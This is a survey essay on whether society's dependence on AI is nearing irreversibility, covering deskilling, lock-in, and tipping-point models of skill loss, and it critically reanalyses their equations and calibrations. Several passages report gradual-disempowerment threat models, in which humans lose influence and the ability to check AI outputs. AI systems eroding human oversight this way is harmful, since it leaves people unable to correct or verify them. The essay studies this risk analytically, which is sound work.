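# Empirical signs that societal dependence on AI is approaching a point of no return

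## What would count as a point of no return

A society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) to the degree that tasks would go undone or be done worse if AI became unavailable. That dependence passes a point of no return when getting back to an adequate standard without AI would take more time or resources than the society could or would spend. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups of philosophers and AI researchers argued that a society could reach this point in small steps, and one group argued that the process has already begun. They mostly describe mechanisms and leave open where the threshold lies. Anyone building or judging a warning system therefore first has to define the event it should warn of.

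### Use and dependence

Use is the easiest thing to count, whether by subscribers, queries or the share of firms with a licence, but these figures don't measure what would happen if the service stopped. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *Korea risks 'capability divide' in its pursuit for AI leadership* (2026), imagines two students with the same model. One has to commit to a first view of her own, weigh several sources, argue for her answer and say where the model changed it, while the other has to do none of this. Their usage logs could look identical, yet without the model the first would probably write her essay more slowly and the second might not write one at all. Conversely, a hospital that runs an AI scheduler once a night uses AI very little, but it depends on that run completely if nobody there remembers how to draw up the rota by hand.

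Dependence also differs from making mistakes with AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) reserves "overreliance" for single acts, such as a programmer accepting suggested code that contains a security hole, and uses "overdependence" for a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. This complicates policy because a more accurate model leads to fewer acts of overreliance but may well deepen dependence by giving people less reason to practise.

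### Four quantities

Four quantities describe where any task stands:

- **Performance with AI**: how well people do the task now, with the tools in place.
- **Present unaided performance**: how well the same people or organisation would do it today without AI.
- **Unaided performance before AI**: how well they, or their predecessors, did it before the tools arrived.
- **Recovery time**: how long unaided performance would take to return to a stated level after AI had gone.

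In a hypothetical example, a radiology department reads 95 of every 100 scans correctly with AI. Without AI, it would read 80 correctly today, down from 88 before it bought the system. An outage would therefore mean 15 fewer correct readings per 100 scans. Eight of those would be lost to deskilling, the decline in unaided skill that comes from lack of practice. The other seven are the improvement AI made on the department's original accuracy.

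The split matters because the harm from an outage can grow without anyone losing skill. If the vendor ships a better model and the department now reads 99 scans correctly, it will read 19 fewer correctly during an outage, even though the radiologists are as good as they were the week before. Reports that outages do more harm every year are therefore weak evidence of lost skill, and even weaker evidence of irreversibility. The figure of 80 also assumes a working fallback, meaning the people, procedures and equipment needed to continue the task without AI. If nobody can find the old worklist software, the department will read fewer than 80 scans correctly on the first day.

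Only recovery time bears directly on "no return". A second department could have the same three scores as the first and still take years longer to recover. In the first, experienced readers are rusty, but three months of practice would bring their skills back. In the second, the experienced readers have retired, and their juniors learned the job with the AI switched on. Because the juniors never had the unaided skill, somebody would have to find teachers before recovery could begin.

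Recovery time means little unless the target level is stated. The department might insist on returning to its old 88 or accept 84 as safe enough. At the scale of a civilisation, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that recovery from collapse doesn't require rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, only regaining enough capacity for a viable future. A lower target shortens the recovery, sometimes by a lot, so two analysts can disagree about whether a society has passed the point of no return only because they chose different targets.

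Once AI tools are everywhere, nobody can go back and measure how well people performed before them, and ordinary output is no longer a substitute for that measurement. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, asks what happens to a culture when a student's essay or an analyst's report no longer implies that its author understood the subject. Grades, filed reports and shipped code used to provide information about unaided skill, but now they mostly record performance with AI, which is the only one of the four quantities that will look fine throughout.

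### Three meanings of "no return"

People use "point of no return" for at least three situations. In the first, a society cannot regain the ability to do a task without AI. In the second, it can, but doing so would take longer than the society can go without the task being done. In the third, it could regain the ability in time, but nobody will pay for it.

In *Spare Capacity*, Kotsko points out that schools rationed calculators carefully, and suspects that free use would have produced a "lost generation" unable to do maths. Even if a country had allowed free use for forty years, recovery would be impossible only if no living person and no surviving book could explain long division, which is absurd. Kotsko notes that the skills people lost to calculators remain available in principle.

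Now suppose the calculators fail one morning. Adults could relearn arithmetic within a year, say, but that is too slow for pharmacists who have doses to work out that afternoon. Finally, suppose the calculators never fail. Everyone agrees that pupils could learn to do arithmetic by hand, but no minister will spend the classroom hours on it. That country will not go back either, though this may be the right choice.

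Each situation calls for different evidence. For the first, an investigator looks for surviving people and records. For the second, the investigator compares the recovery time with how long the society can do without the task. That limit varies enormously. A three-year recovery would be intolerable for emergency medicine but a nuisance for advertising copy. The third situation depends on willingness to pay, which can change overnight. After a war or a scandal, a country may fund training it had refused to fund for decades. The same crisis makes the second situation worse because it shortens the time people can wait.

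Refusal to pay for reversing a dependence becomes lock-in when the original reasons for the dependence are gone but it persists because leaving it is too expensive. If the calculators began to give wrong answers and the country still would not pay for retraining, it would be locked in. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a strict form of path dependence in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. It distinguishes material lock-in, in infrastructure and supply chains that are expensive to change once built, from cognitive and institutional lock-in. One can occur without the other, since a country could own spare data centres but have nobody left who knows how to do the work.

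### Person, profession, organisation, state

Each of the four quantities has to be assessed for a particular person, profession or organisation, and the answers differ by level. A profession can lose a skill even while many of its members keep it, if too few of them teach. An organisation can lose its fallback without any individual losing skill, by letting staff go and discarding the manual procedure. Ibrahim and colleagues give an example from medicine, where doctors' diagnostic ability may wither while departments separately rebuild their workflows around AI and cut human oversight. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise treats the eroded capacity of organisations as a problem alongside the falling value of individual expertise.

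A country may be less able to cope without AI than its organisations' separate plans suggest. Ten hospitals may each have a plan for an AI outage that is sound on its own, but every plan may rely on the same agency for temporary staff. Each hospital would pass its own audit, but if the agency can staff only one hospital at a time, the country has one-tenth of the fallback capacity that the audits imply.

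A finding that individuals can no longer do a task alone is not by itself a sign of trouble, because human ability depends on networks of people as much as on individuals. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), an essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recalls the old observation that nobody knows how to make a pencil: it takes foresters, miners, chemists and lacquerers. The relevant test is whether the group that has to do the task could still do it.

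### Where the worry comes from

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. In the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger that it would once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh draws this decline as a zigzag with partial recoveries.

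If the second hypothesis is right, the trigger may be modest and hard to foresee, so a warning system should track resilience, and a few good months are weak evidence of safety. But Kasirzadeh considers disruptions well beyond dependence, including mass manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks, and sets aside the question of where the critical thresholds lie.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives dependence a much more central role. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, payment for labour accounts for about 60% of national output and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need compliant taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.

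If AI replaces people in those roles, both sources of influence weaken, and the second may disappear unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Systems that already reward some outcomes that are bad for people would then produce those outcomes more efficiently. Problems in one system would also spread to others, as when firms enriched by automation lobby for laws that favour more of it. The result, in their account, is an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, which could happen without any AI system plotting it.

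Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make this hard to stop even if people saw it coming. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. They add that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI to support displaced workers, citizens come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Their nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue, needs little tax from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them.

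This argument is serious, but it rests on incentives and analogy, and it depends mainly on how strongly competition constrains people's choices. It concerns influence more than skill. People might keep every skill they have and still lose their leverage because nobody needs those skills any more. Rebuilding unaided ability would then be necessary for a return, but not sufficient. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over tasks does not by itself permanently disempower people, since they may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The test is whether these still offer a realistic way back.

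In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues define "AI Lock-In" as excessive reliance that leads to deskilling, reduces people's capacity to function independently and leaves systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They see it emerging at individual, societal and national levels, and expect service disruptions or geopolitical conflict to make it far worse. Their definition includes much that a society could reverse in a few months. The difficulty of leaving, which distinguishes lock-in from mere dependence, appears only in their call to act before such dependencies become entrenched.

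*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) groups Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's papers as work on gradual AI risks and finds limited empirical evidence on how such risks will play out, especially for individuals. Kulveit and colleagues propose some metrics but list the tipping points among the open research questions.

### Electricity, writing and other one-way steps

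Much irreversible dependence has been harmless or done far more good than harm. No rich country could give up electricity, and none wants to. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory, a fear that the science journalist Miriam Frankel, in New Scientist, judges misplaced. Appiah grants that literacy dulled feats of memory and that calculators hurt mental arithmetic, but points out that literacy also brought new powers of analysis and that calculators let more people do mathematics. *The AI Deskilling Paradox* mentions the archers whom gunpowder put out of work, and armies have not tried to bring them back. More generally, *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building thinking systems out of brains and tools as basic human nature.

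These examples show that irreversible dependence is not bad in itself. They are mostly cases of the third meaning, where people could go back with difficulty but see no reason to. Using them as precedents for AI also assumes that the technology will remain available, as Appiah does openly when he describes the new digital architecture as one that "isn't going anywhere". The difficulty of going back hardly matters if AI stays available, affordable and trustworthy, but it does matter if a supplier fails, a foreign government cuts off access, or the systems turn out to be doing something their users would not accept. The list of precedents is also selective, since people who want to show that dependence is harmless naturally cite the inventions that lasted.

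Three features might set AI apart, and they are not equally strong.

One criterion is the breadth of the skills that AI displaces. Kulveit and colleagues observe that calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide when and how to apply it, whereas AI can increasingly do both. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast the narrow deskilling caused by calculators with broad deskilling across reasoning, writing and judgment. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy conference abstract, tries to distinguish harmless outsourcing, such as using a robot vacuum cleaner, from outsourcing that people should avoid, such as having a language model write one's first academic essay. It proposes that certain skills are fundamental and that people should keep them. Breadth alone is not enough to mark a point of no return, since electricity is also a very broad technology. Breadth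 matters when the displaced skills include those a society would need to rebuild the rest.

Another candidate is the small number of AI suppliers. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that hospitals, utilities and public safety bodies may all buy the same systems, and organisations that share a model can fail at the same time. A hospital in trouble usually sends patients to the next one, but that doesn't help if the next one has lost the same model. This weakness can be fixed, though. Electricity grids have a version of it too, and countries manage it with reserves, generators and engineers who know how to restart a dead network.

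Dependence on AI can leave people unable to check its work, a problem with no good parallel in electricity. A power failure is obvious, but a wrong diagnosis or a bad legal argument looks much like a good one, and spotting it takes skill that may have faded. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people who become passive supervisors and lose the awareness needed to detect anomalies, challenge an output or step in. Kulveit and colleagues foresee officials who rely on more AI to review AI decisions. A society in that position might have good reason to turn back but be unable to see it.

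Ibrahim and colleagues base their case partly on the claim that language models are not yet reliably correct, and that part weakens as models improve. Their point about checking does not weaken in the same way, because better models make fewer errors and so give people less practice at catching them. Appiah sees a reason for hope in a 2024 study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. He suggests that mastery is moving from production to appraisal. He may be right, but time spent on assessment is a poor measure of the ability to assess, and those programmers had presumably learned to write code first. The most important disagreement between optimists and pessimists is probably over whether people who never did the work can judge it.

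### The way back and the warning

If the imaginary country banned its calculators tomorrow, people's arithmetic would not recover immediately. Kotsko observes that the longer unrestricted use had gone on, the harder recovery would be, especially once the children who grew up with calculators had become the maths teachers. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing a cause does not undo its effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a slow loss of human capability in which each choice to rely on AI is rational for the person who makes it but leaves independent action slightly harder than before. Some researchers have modelled the idea mathematically. For example, the model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) contains a threshold beyond which human capability collapses.

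Because of hysteresis, dependence on AI can take longer to reverse than to develop, so a society that waits for trouble may be unable to reverse course in time. It therefore needs a leading indicator, a measurement that changes early enough before the event for people to act. Most familiar statistics would change too late. Kulveit and colleagues expect, for example, that economic output could grow quickly while human influence declines. Recovery time would be ideal to track, but measuring it directly means taking AI away from people and waiting for them to recover. Few organisations will do that just to get a measurement, so researchers need proxies.

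*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, before AI can do the job. The time needed to rebuild the skill would then start to grow while current performance, with or without AI, still looked normal. A warning has to come early enough to train replacements, so if newcomers need ten years of supervised practice, it has to come at least ten years before the last capable supervisors retire.

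## How dependence on AI could become hard to reverse

If a team hands half its work to AI, its unaided skill falls to a lower level, but the skill rises again if the team later takes the work back. Losing a skill through disuse therefore does not by itself create a point of no return. Several models published in 2026 add a feedback in which falling skill makes working without AI less worthwhile, so people hand over more work and practise even less. If this feedback is strong enough, the population becomes bistable, meaning that the same tools on the same terms can, depending on its history, leave it either skilled or dependent.

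Nobody has yet fitted such a model to data that track people's AI use alongside their unaided skill. The models are still useful for deciding what to measure. One of the most alarming conclusions drawn from them, that recovery would take centuries, does not follow from the equations behind it.

### How a population tips

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a large population doing one kind of task, such as writing text or code, in which each person works either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns b_h × s, where s is that person's unaided skill, which is at most 1. Someone using AI earns b_a − c × x, where b_a is the basic benefit of AI, x is the share of people using it, and c is the strength of crowding, the value that AI-assisted work loses as more people produce similar things. An AI user's earnings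 don't depend on their own skill.

A person's skill drifts towards 1 while they work alone and towards a floor, η, while they use AI. People occasionally compare their earnings with those of someone chosen at random, and they tend to copy whoever earns more. They also switch between working alone and using AI at random, at a rate m.

The simplest version gives everyone who works alone the average skill of the whole population. In the main example b_h = 1, c = 0.25, η = 0 and m = 0.002, so a fully skilled person earns 1 and permanent AI use eventually destroys all skill. Average skill then settles at 1 − x, and the advantage of using AI is

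b_a − 0.25x − (1 − x) = b_a − 1 + 0.75x

The plus sign in front of 0.75x is the feedback. As more people use AI, crowding takes a little off its earnings, but the loss of skill takes four times as much off the earnings from working alone. Copying changes the share of users at the rate x(1 − x)(b_a − 1 + 0.75x), and random switching adds m(1 − 2x). The share stops changing when these two add up to zero, which happens when

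b_a = 1 − 0.75x − m(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x))

| Share using AI (x) | Benefit of AI at which that share is in balance (b_a) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.795 |
| 5.2% | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.907 |
| 50% | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.343 |
| 94.8% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.455 |

Reading down the table, the benefit rises, falls and rises again. The balance is stable only where it rises. In the falling stretch, a few extra users make AI pay better still, so more people join and the population runs away from the balance point. The turning points are the folds, the values of a slowly changing condition at which a stable state disappears. To find them, set the slope of the curve to zero:

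−0.75 + m(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²) = 0

With m = 0.002, the sum in brackets has to equal 375, which happens at x = 0.052 and x = 0.948. Putting those shares into the formula for b_a gives 0.925 and 0.325.

Suppose AI improves slowly. When its benefit reaches 0.9, only about 2% of people use it. Just past 0.925, the share rises from 5% to over 99%, and average unaided skill eventually drops from 0.95 to almost nothing. If the benefit then falls back to 0.9, or even to 0.5, nearly everyone keeps using AI. People return to working alone only when the benefit falls below 0.325.

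They are also worse off in the model. Before the jump, people working alone earned about 0.95. Afterwards, almost everyone earns about 0.68, which is 0.925 minus nearly the full crowding cost of 0.25. This result came from people copying whoever was earning more at the time, without anyone choosing it.

If AI disappeared altogether, though, everyone in this model would go back to practising, and skill would return at the same rate at which it faded. So people in the model could go back to working without AI, but they don't, because anyone who tries it alone earns next to nothing at first.

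The loop exists only under certain conditions. The sum 1/x² + 1/(1 − x)² is never less than 8, a value it takes when exactly half the population uses AI, so the curve has folds only if

b_h(1 − η) − c > 8m

In the example, the two values are far apart, at 0.75 and 0.016. But if people who use AI kept at least 73% of full skill, the loop would vanish, and any change in use caused by a change in AI's benefit could be reversed by a later change in that benefit. Crowding also matters, and it varies by task. For example, originality is worth money in advertising but not in reading medical scans. With c set to zero and the other numbers unchanged, the folds are at about 0.91 and 0.09, so AI would have to become nearly worthless before people gave it up.

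In the model, making AI's work more varied makes widespread use a good deal harder to reverse, because variety reduces crowding, the only thing that holds use back. In a more detailed version of the example, cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 hardly moves the upper fold, where widespread use takes hold (from 0.96 to 0.95), but lowers the lower fold, where it ends, from 0.79 to 0.65.

### Why individual skill narrows the loop

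The more detailed version drops the assumption that people who work without AI have only average skill. They have been practising, so they should be better than average. As AI spreads, their earnings therefore hold up better than they would with average skill, which weakens the feedback.

How much it weakens depends on a ratio that Frigerio and colleagues call ρ (rho), the speed at which skill changes divided by the speed at which people change their habits. If people switch between AI and solo work every few days, everyone has a similar mix of practice behind them and ρ is small. If they stay with one way of working for months, the two groups drift apart and ρ is large. The condition for a loop becomes

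b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

When ρ is about 1, the first term in the example halves and the left-hand side falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The folds move to 0.79 and 0.96, so the gap between tipping and return shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17. Simulations with 4,000 individuals tip close to those values. The loop disappears when ρ is above about 2.8.

The ratio is measurable, at least in principle:

ρ = 0.69 × (how long a person's choice to use AI persists) / (half-life of an unpractised skill)

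If the half-life is 48 days, an estimate discussed below, and people's choices typically persist for a week, ρ is 0.1 and the simple model is nearly right. ρ rises to 1 if choices persist for ten weeks, and if they persist for more than about six months, the example has no loop.

Persistent habits also have a drawback. As they become more persistent (larger ρ), the population splits into people with nearly full skill and people with almost none. Frigerio and colleagues compare populations with the same share of AI users and the same predicted average skill of 0.60. When ρ is small, almost everyone's skill is close to 0.60, and when it is large, hardly anyone's is. The divided population may well be better for a society worried about recovery, since it still contains people who can teach, but it may be worse for someone who needs a competent doctor tonight and gets one at random.

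Another test needs no estimate of ρ. In a population where AI use and skill have stopped drifting, the skill gap between people working alone and AI users should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x). If half the population uses AI and η is zero, a variance of 0.125 implies a gap of 0.5. A single survey could check this, but few occupations in 2026 are likely to be settled enough for the relation to hold.

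### Better AI, more ways to lose a skill

The tipping does not need a crowd. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find it in a single learner who faces many similar tasks and adjusts how many to delegate according to results. The learner has skill θ and delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI with skill θ_a. With a prime marking the rate of change, the equations are

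θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill on the tasks the learner keeps, and disuse erodes skill on the tasks delegated to AI. Δ sets how strong this erosion is. The squared terms in the second equation are the expected losses from working alone and from using AI, so delegation grows when the AI is better than the learner and shrinks when it is worse. The constant κ sets how quickly habits respond.

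The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. Between them is a saddle, an unstable balance point from which a small push can send the learner toward either outcome. It lies where the learner is exactly as good as the AI and delegates a share (1 − θ_a)/(1 − (1 − Δ)θ_a). A line through the saddle separates the learners who will end up skilled from those who won't.

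When the AI has a skill of 0.5 and Δ is 2, the saddle is at a delegation of one third. A learner of skill 0.5 who starts slightly below that share eventually masters the task, while one who starts slightly above it loses the skill altogether. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the saddle moves to a learner of skill 0.8 who delegates 11%. In this model, less skilled learners can never delegate more than skilled ones without losing the skill, so the learner at 0.5 now has to start at 11% or less to avoid losing it. Huang and Vishnoi prove the general result that the set of starting points leading to low skill grows as AI improves.

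Early performance data would not reveal this. When learners start out worse than the AI, delegating to it can improve their work at first, but learners who work without AI always overtake them in the end. The better the AI, the longer that can take. A trial that stopped before then would show a benefit, and that benefit would last longest in exactly the cases where the low-skill region is largest.

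However, the model guarantees that people who practise alone eventually overtake AI users only because it optimistically assumes that anyone who practises alone long enough reaches perfect performance, while the AI never does. Where AI is better than the best specialists, its users' output may never fall behind, so a warning system triggered only by worse results may never go off.

Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a qualitative account and have not calibrated it. Its most practical result may be that if a rule holds the delegated share p constant, all learners end at the same skill level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever skill they start with. If they delegate a third of the work and Δ is 2, they all end at half skill. A quota of unaided work would therefore still allow some deskilling but prevent a runaway decline.

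### Losses that managers would choose

In the models so far, people become dependent on AI without intending to. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead models a manager who knows exactly how AI use erodes a worker's skill and chooses how much the worker uses it. Skill settles at a level proportional to the share of work done without AI, so a worker who uses AI for half the job ends up at half of their potential.

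One illustration concerns a tool that helps novices and veterans equally. Suppose the tool's own contribution, before diminishing returns, equals the full output of a skilled worker. With the illustration's values for learning speed and impatience, the manager's best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises at once from 1.00 to about 1.11, then falls as skill fades and settles at 0.98. The manager accepts the eventual loss because the gain comes sooner.

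If workers made that choice for themselves, it would be an informed trade. Caosun and Aral call it the augmentation trap when a manager cares less about the future than the worker does, or ignores the value the worker's skill has outside the job. The worker can then end up worse off than without AI. They also find that when the tool's usefulness depends little on expertise, a permanent skill gap can open between workers, with experienced people reaching their full potential while novices' skill falls to zero.

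In this model, the decision-maker already knows about the skill loss, so publishing a better forecast of it would change nothing unless the forecast reached someone the loss would harm. Most proposals for monitoring assume instead that people would act if they knew.

### The order of learning

In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) varies a tool's availability instead of its benefit. Competence grows with the steps people do themselves and decays with those they offload. Offloading rises sharply once competence drops below a threshold. For a well-trained person, competence collapses when availability rises above about 87% of its maximum and recovers only when availability falls below about 38%.

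Someone who never learned the skill gets trapped at 0.38, while an expert using the same tool gets trapped only at 0.87. The novice starts in the low-skill state and stays there as long as that state exists, whereas the expert stays in the high-skill state until it disappears. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before introducing the calculator and programming before introducing coding agents. A generation taught in the reverse order, he argues, would end up dependent even if it later used the tools no more than its elders.

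He adds that a sufficiently opaque tool, such as satellite navigation, ruins everyone's competence regardless of training, because users cannot reconstruct its workings in their minds. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that a user's competence cannot exceed the limit set by the tool's transparency. The model lowers starting competence to that limit, so a navigator with thirty years' experience of paper charts enters the simulation knowing no more than the device can teach. The claim about the order of learning deserves more weight because it does not need that assumption.

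Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of his theory. He rates it as strong for skill decay and for offloading, but as moderate and indirect for two stable states. The evidence for two stable states comes mainly from accounts of pilots who fly by hand less, lose confidence and so rely on the autopilot more. A direct experiment is still missing, and he proposes one that would make a tool more available to a group of people, then less available, and test whether their competence returns by the same path.

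Krakauer also estimates half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones, fitted to the summary trend of a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who stopped using a skill after training. Each half-life is the time it takes for half of the eventual loss to occur, not the time it takes to lose half of the skill. The estimates fit badly with the adults who can still do long division decades after school. Krakauer's answer is that well-trained people stay competent enough to keep practicing, and so remain in the upper state. That may be true, but it means the 48-day figure shouldn't be applied to veteran surgeons without testing them.

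Another paper, *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé and co-authors, 2026), treats AI use as something that spreads socially. According to Frigerio and colleagues, its model also produces tipping points, hysteresis and lock-in. The agreement among all these models is weaker evidence than it looks. Krakauer is a co-author of the virus paper, and Frigerio and colleagues take their decay times partly from him. More importantly, almost all the models that tip include the same feedback, in which low skill leads to more reliance on AI. If people who are losing skill don't rely more on AI, most of the modelled tipping points disappear.

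### The claimed threshold of 0.85

Park and colleagues go further than the others and put a number on the danger. Human capability, H, and the delegated share of tasks, D, obey

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In Park and colleagues' model, people learn at rate α on the tasks they keep and forget at rate β on those they delegate. A small constant, ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing. People delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and under social pressure, which depends on the average delegation, D̄. In simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when K is 0.85 and to 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where the fall is steepest.

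The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people who all start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. The equations themselves change qualitatively only at K = 1, and for every K below that, both the skilled and dependent states are stable. With the baseline settings, delegation begins to grow from the simulations' starting point once K exceeds 0.7, and the outcome then depends on whether skill rises fast enough to stop it. In another of the paper's calculations, people start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their work, and capability stays near 1 for every K below 1.

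Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary early. Fluctuations may contribute, but the robustness checks that put the threshold between 0.82 and 0.92 vary the rates of learning, forgetting and adoption while keeping the same starting point. If the threshold depends on where people begin, it is a boundary in skill and reliance, like Huang and Vishnoi's, and can't be expressed as a single level of AI capability.

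The paper places real systems on the scale by dividing an AI model's score by a human expert's on four tests: a general knowledge benchmark, a coding benchmark, a medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 0.86 and GPT-4.1 0.96. But K has to be on the same scale as H, where zero means no capability, and a zero on these exams doesn't mean that. Random guessing on a test with four options per question earns 25%, which already gives a ratio of 0.28 against an expert score of 90%. The disputed bar exam result alone moves GPT-4 from 0.86 to 0.83, which is below the threshold. And if the measure were right, the world would have crossed the threshold in 2023 or 2024, so the measure could no longer provide advance warning.

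The calibration has similar problems. Park and colleagues estimate β from one reported decline in each of four fields: students' exam results, endoscopists' detection rates, GPS users' spatial memory and airline pilots' situational awareness. As they acknowledge, a model with one free parameter can always fit a single decline perfectly. They say the resulting rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per ninety-minute session with a rate per month. For the GPS users, they turn a correlation of −0.68 into a 30% decline, but a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how far either has moved.

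They treat the pilots' 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of capability because nearly all the pilots could once pass. Suppose scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5 and the pass mark is 70, so about 98% pass. If the average falls to 71.5, 38% fail, but the typical pilot's score has dropped by only about 11%. A different pass mark or spread would give a different answer, so the failure rate alone does not determine the size of the loss.

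The largest test by Park and colleagues uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, taken from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. Their three-parameter model accounts for 94.6% of the variation. It uses each country's internet adoption to measure delegation, although hardly any of those pupils had access to generative AI. Much else changed over those two decades, and they accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

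The fit has two further problems. The model is counted as having three parameters, but it also needs a starting level for each of the 15 countries. Counting those 15 numbers would eliminate its lead over simpler curves on the criterion used to compare them. The test also takes internet adoption as an external input, so it uses only the equation for capability. The model cannot produce tipping without the equation for delegation, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a threshold.

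Park and colleagues write that existing evidence supports the decay rates but not the structural predictions. They call the 0.85 threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", a caveat that should accompany any use of the figure.

### Would recovery take centuries?

The same paper states that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. It also gives about 2,000 time units for the climb from zero to half capability and, elsewhere, 77.8 units for recovery. These cannot all be right, and the equation can be solved to find the correct recovery time.

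With AI gone, D is zero and only learning remains:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

At H = 0 capability grows at the rate αε, which is tiny. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), or 100/α, with α at its baseline of 0.05. That would be a sensible estimate if growth stayed as slow as it is at the start, but each bit of recovered skill speeds up the learning of the next. Solving the equation gives the time to reach a capability H from zero:

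t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(102), or 4.62, so recovery takes about 4.6/α, which is 92 time units when α is 0.05. The claimed 2,000 is more than twenty times too long. Under total delegation, with forgetting at its baseline of 0.03, capability takes about 150 units to fall from 1 to 0.01, which contradicts the paper's claim that recovery is "orders of magnitude slower" than loss.

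The baseline doesn't specify its unit of time, so 92 units could be under two years if a unit is a week, or 92 years if it is a year. The learning rate fitted to the PISA scores is lower, 0.013, and if that is an annual rate, the formula gives about 350 years. But that rate describes how slowly national averages drift. Each cohort of children goes from knowing no mathematics to sitting the PISA test in about ten years, so the rate can't be the speed at which people relearn.

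By this formula, a fall in the learning rate is more worrying than a loss of residual skill, which affects recovery time only through a logarithm. Making ε a hundred times smaller would roughly double the recovery time, while making the learning rate a hundred times smaller would multiply it by a hundred. In practice the learning rate depends on teachers, training places and material to practise on, all of which the model holds fixed. A society that lets almost everyone's skill lapse but keeps a working way to teach it is therefore in a much better position than one that keeps the skill but loses the way to teach it.

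All of this assumes that delegation stops. Under the second equation, people keep returning to delegation while AI remains available and better than the learner, and at total delegation nobody learns anything. Partial measures help less than their headline figures suggest. In the simulations with K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided preserves "92% more" capability, but for people who began at 0.8, that means 0.31 instead of 0.16.

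### What to measure

Every model includes skill decay, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate how fast unaided skill falls from where it stops falling. A surgeon who quickly loses 10% and then no more is in a different position from one who loses 10% a year indefinitely, though both have lost 10% after twelve months. In Frigerio and colleagues' example, whether a loop exists at all depends on where the decline stops. Finding that point takes at least three unaided tests of the same people over time.

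Relearning speed has to be measured separately, because in several of the models it is only an assumption. Frigerio and colleagues assume that skill returns exactly as fast as it fades, and Caosun and Aral use a single rate for both in the main version of their model. Krakauer distinguishes skills that are gone from skills that are only hard to reach, which should come back much faster. An observer would have to measure how quickly people acquire the skill separately for those who once had it and those who never did, because an average across both groups would describe neither.

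Persistence of AI use, meaning whether the same people use it day after day, is easy to track but also easy to miss. Two firms could each have AI handle half the work. In one, every employee alternates between days with AI and days without it. In the other, half the staff always use AI and half never do. The simple model, with its wide loop, suits the first firm, while the second should show a weak loop and a widening gap in skill between the two groups. Total usage is identical, so telling the firms apart requires records that follow individuals.

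Combined with test results, the same records show the spread of skill as well as its mean. Huang and Vishnoi outline how to collect both during ordinary work by logging which tasks people delegate, setting aside some tasks at random for them to do alone, and running the AI by itself on comparable tasks. This measures skill, reliance and AI quality on a common scale, which is enough to estimate the dividing line and see who is near it. It would also test the feedback that the folds depend on, by showing whether people delegate more after their unaided results get worse and whether they take the work back when those results improve.

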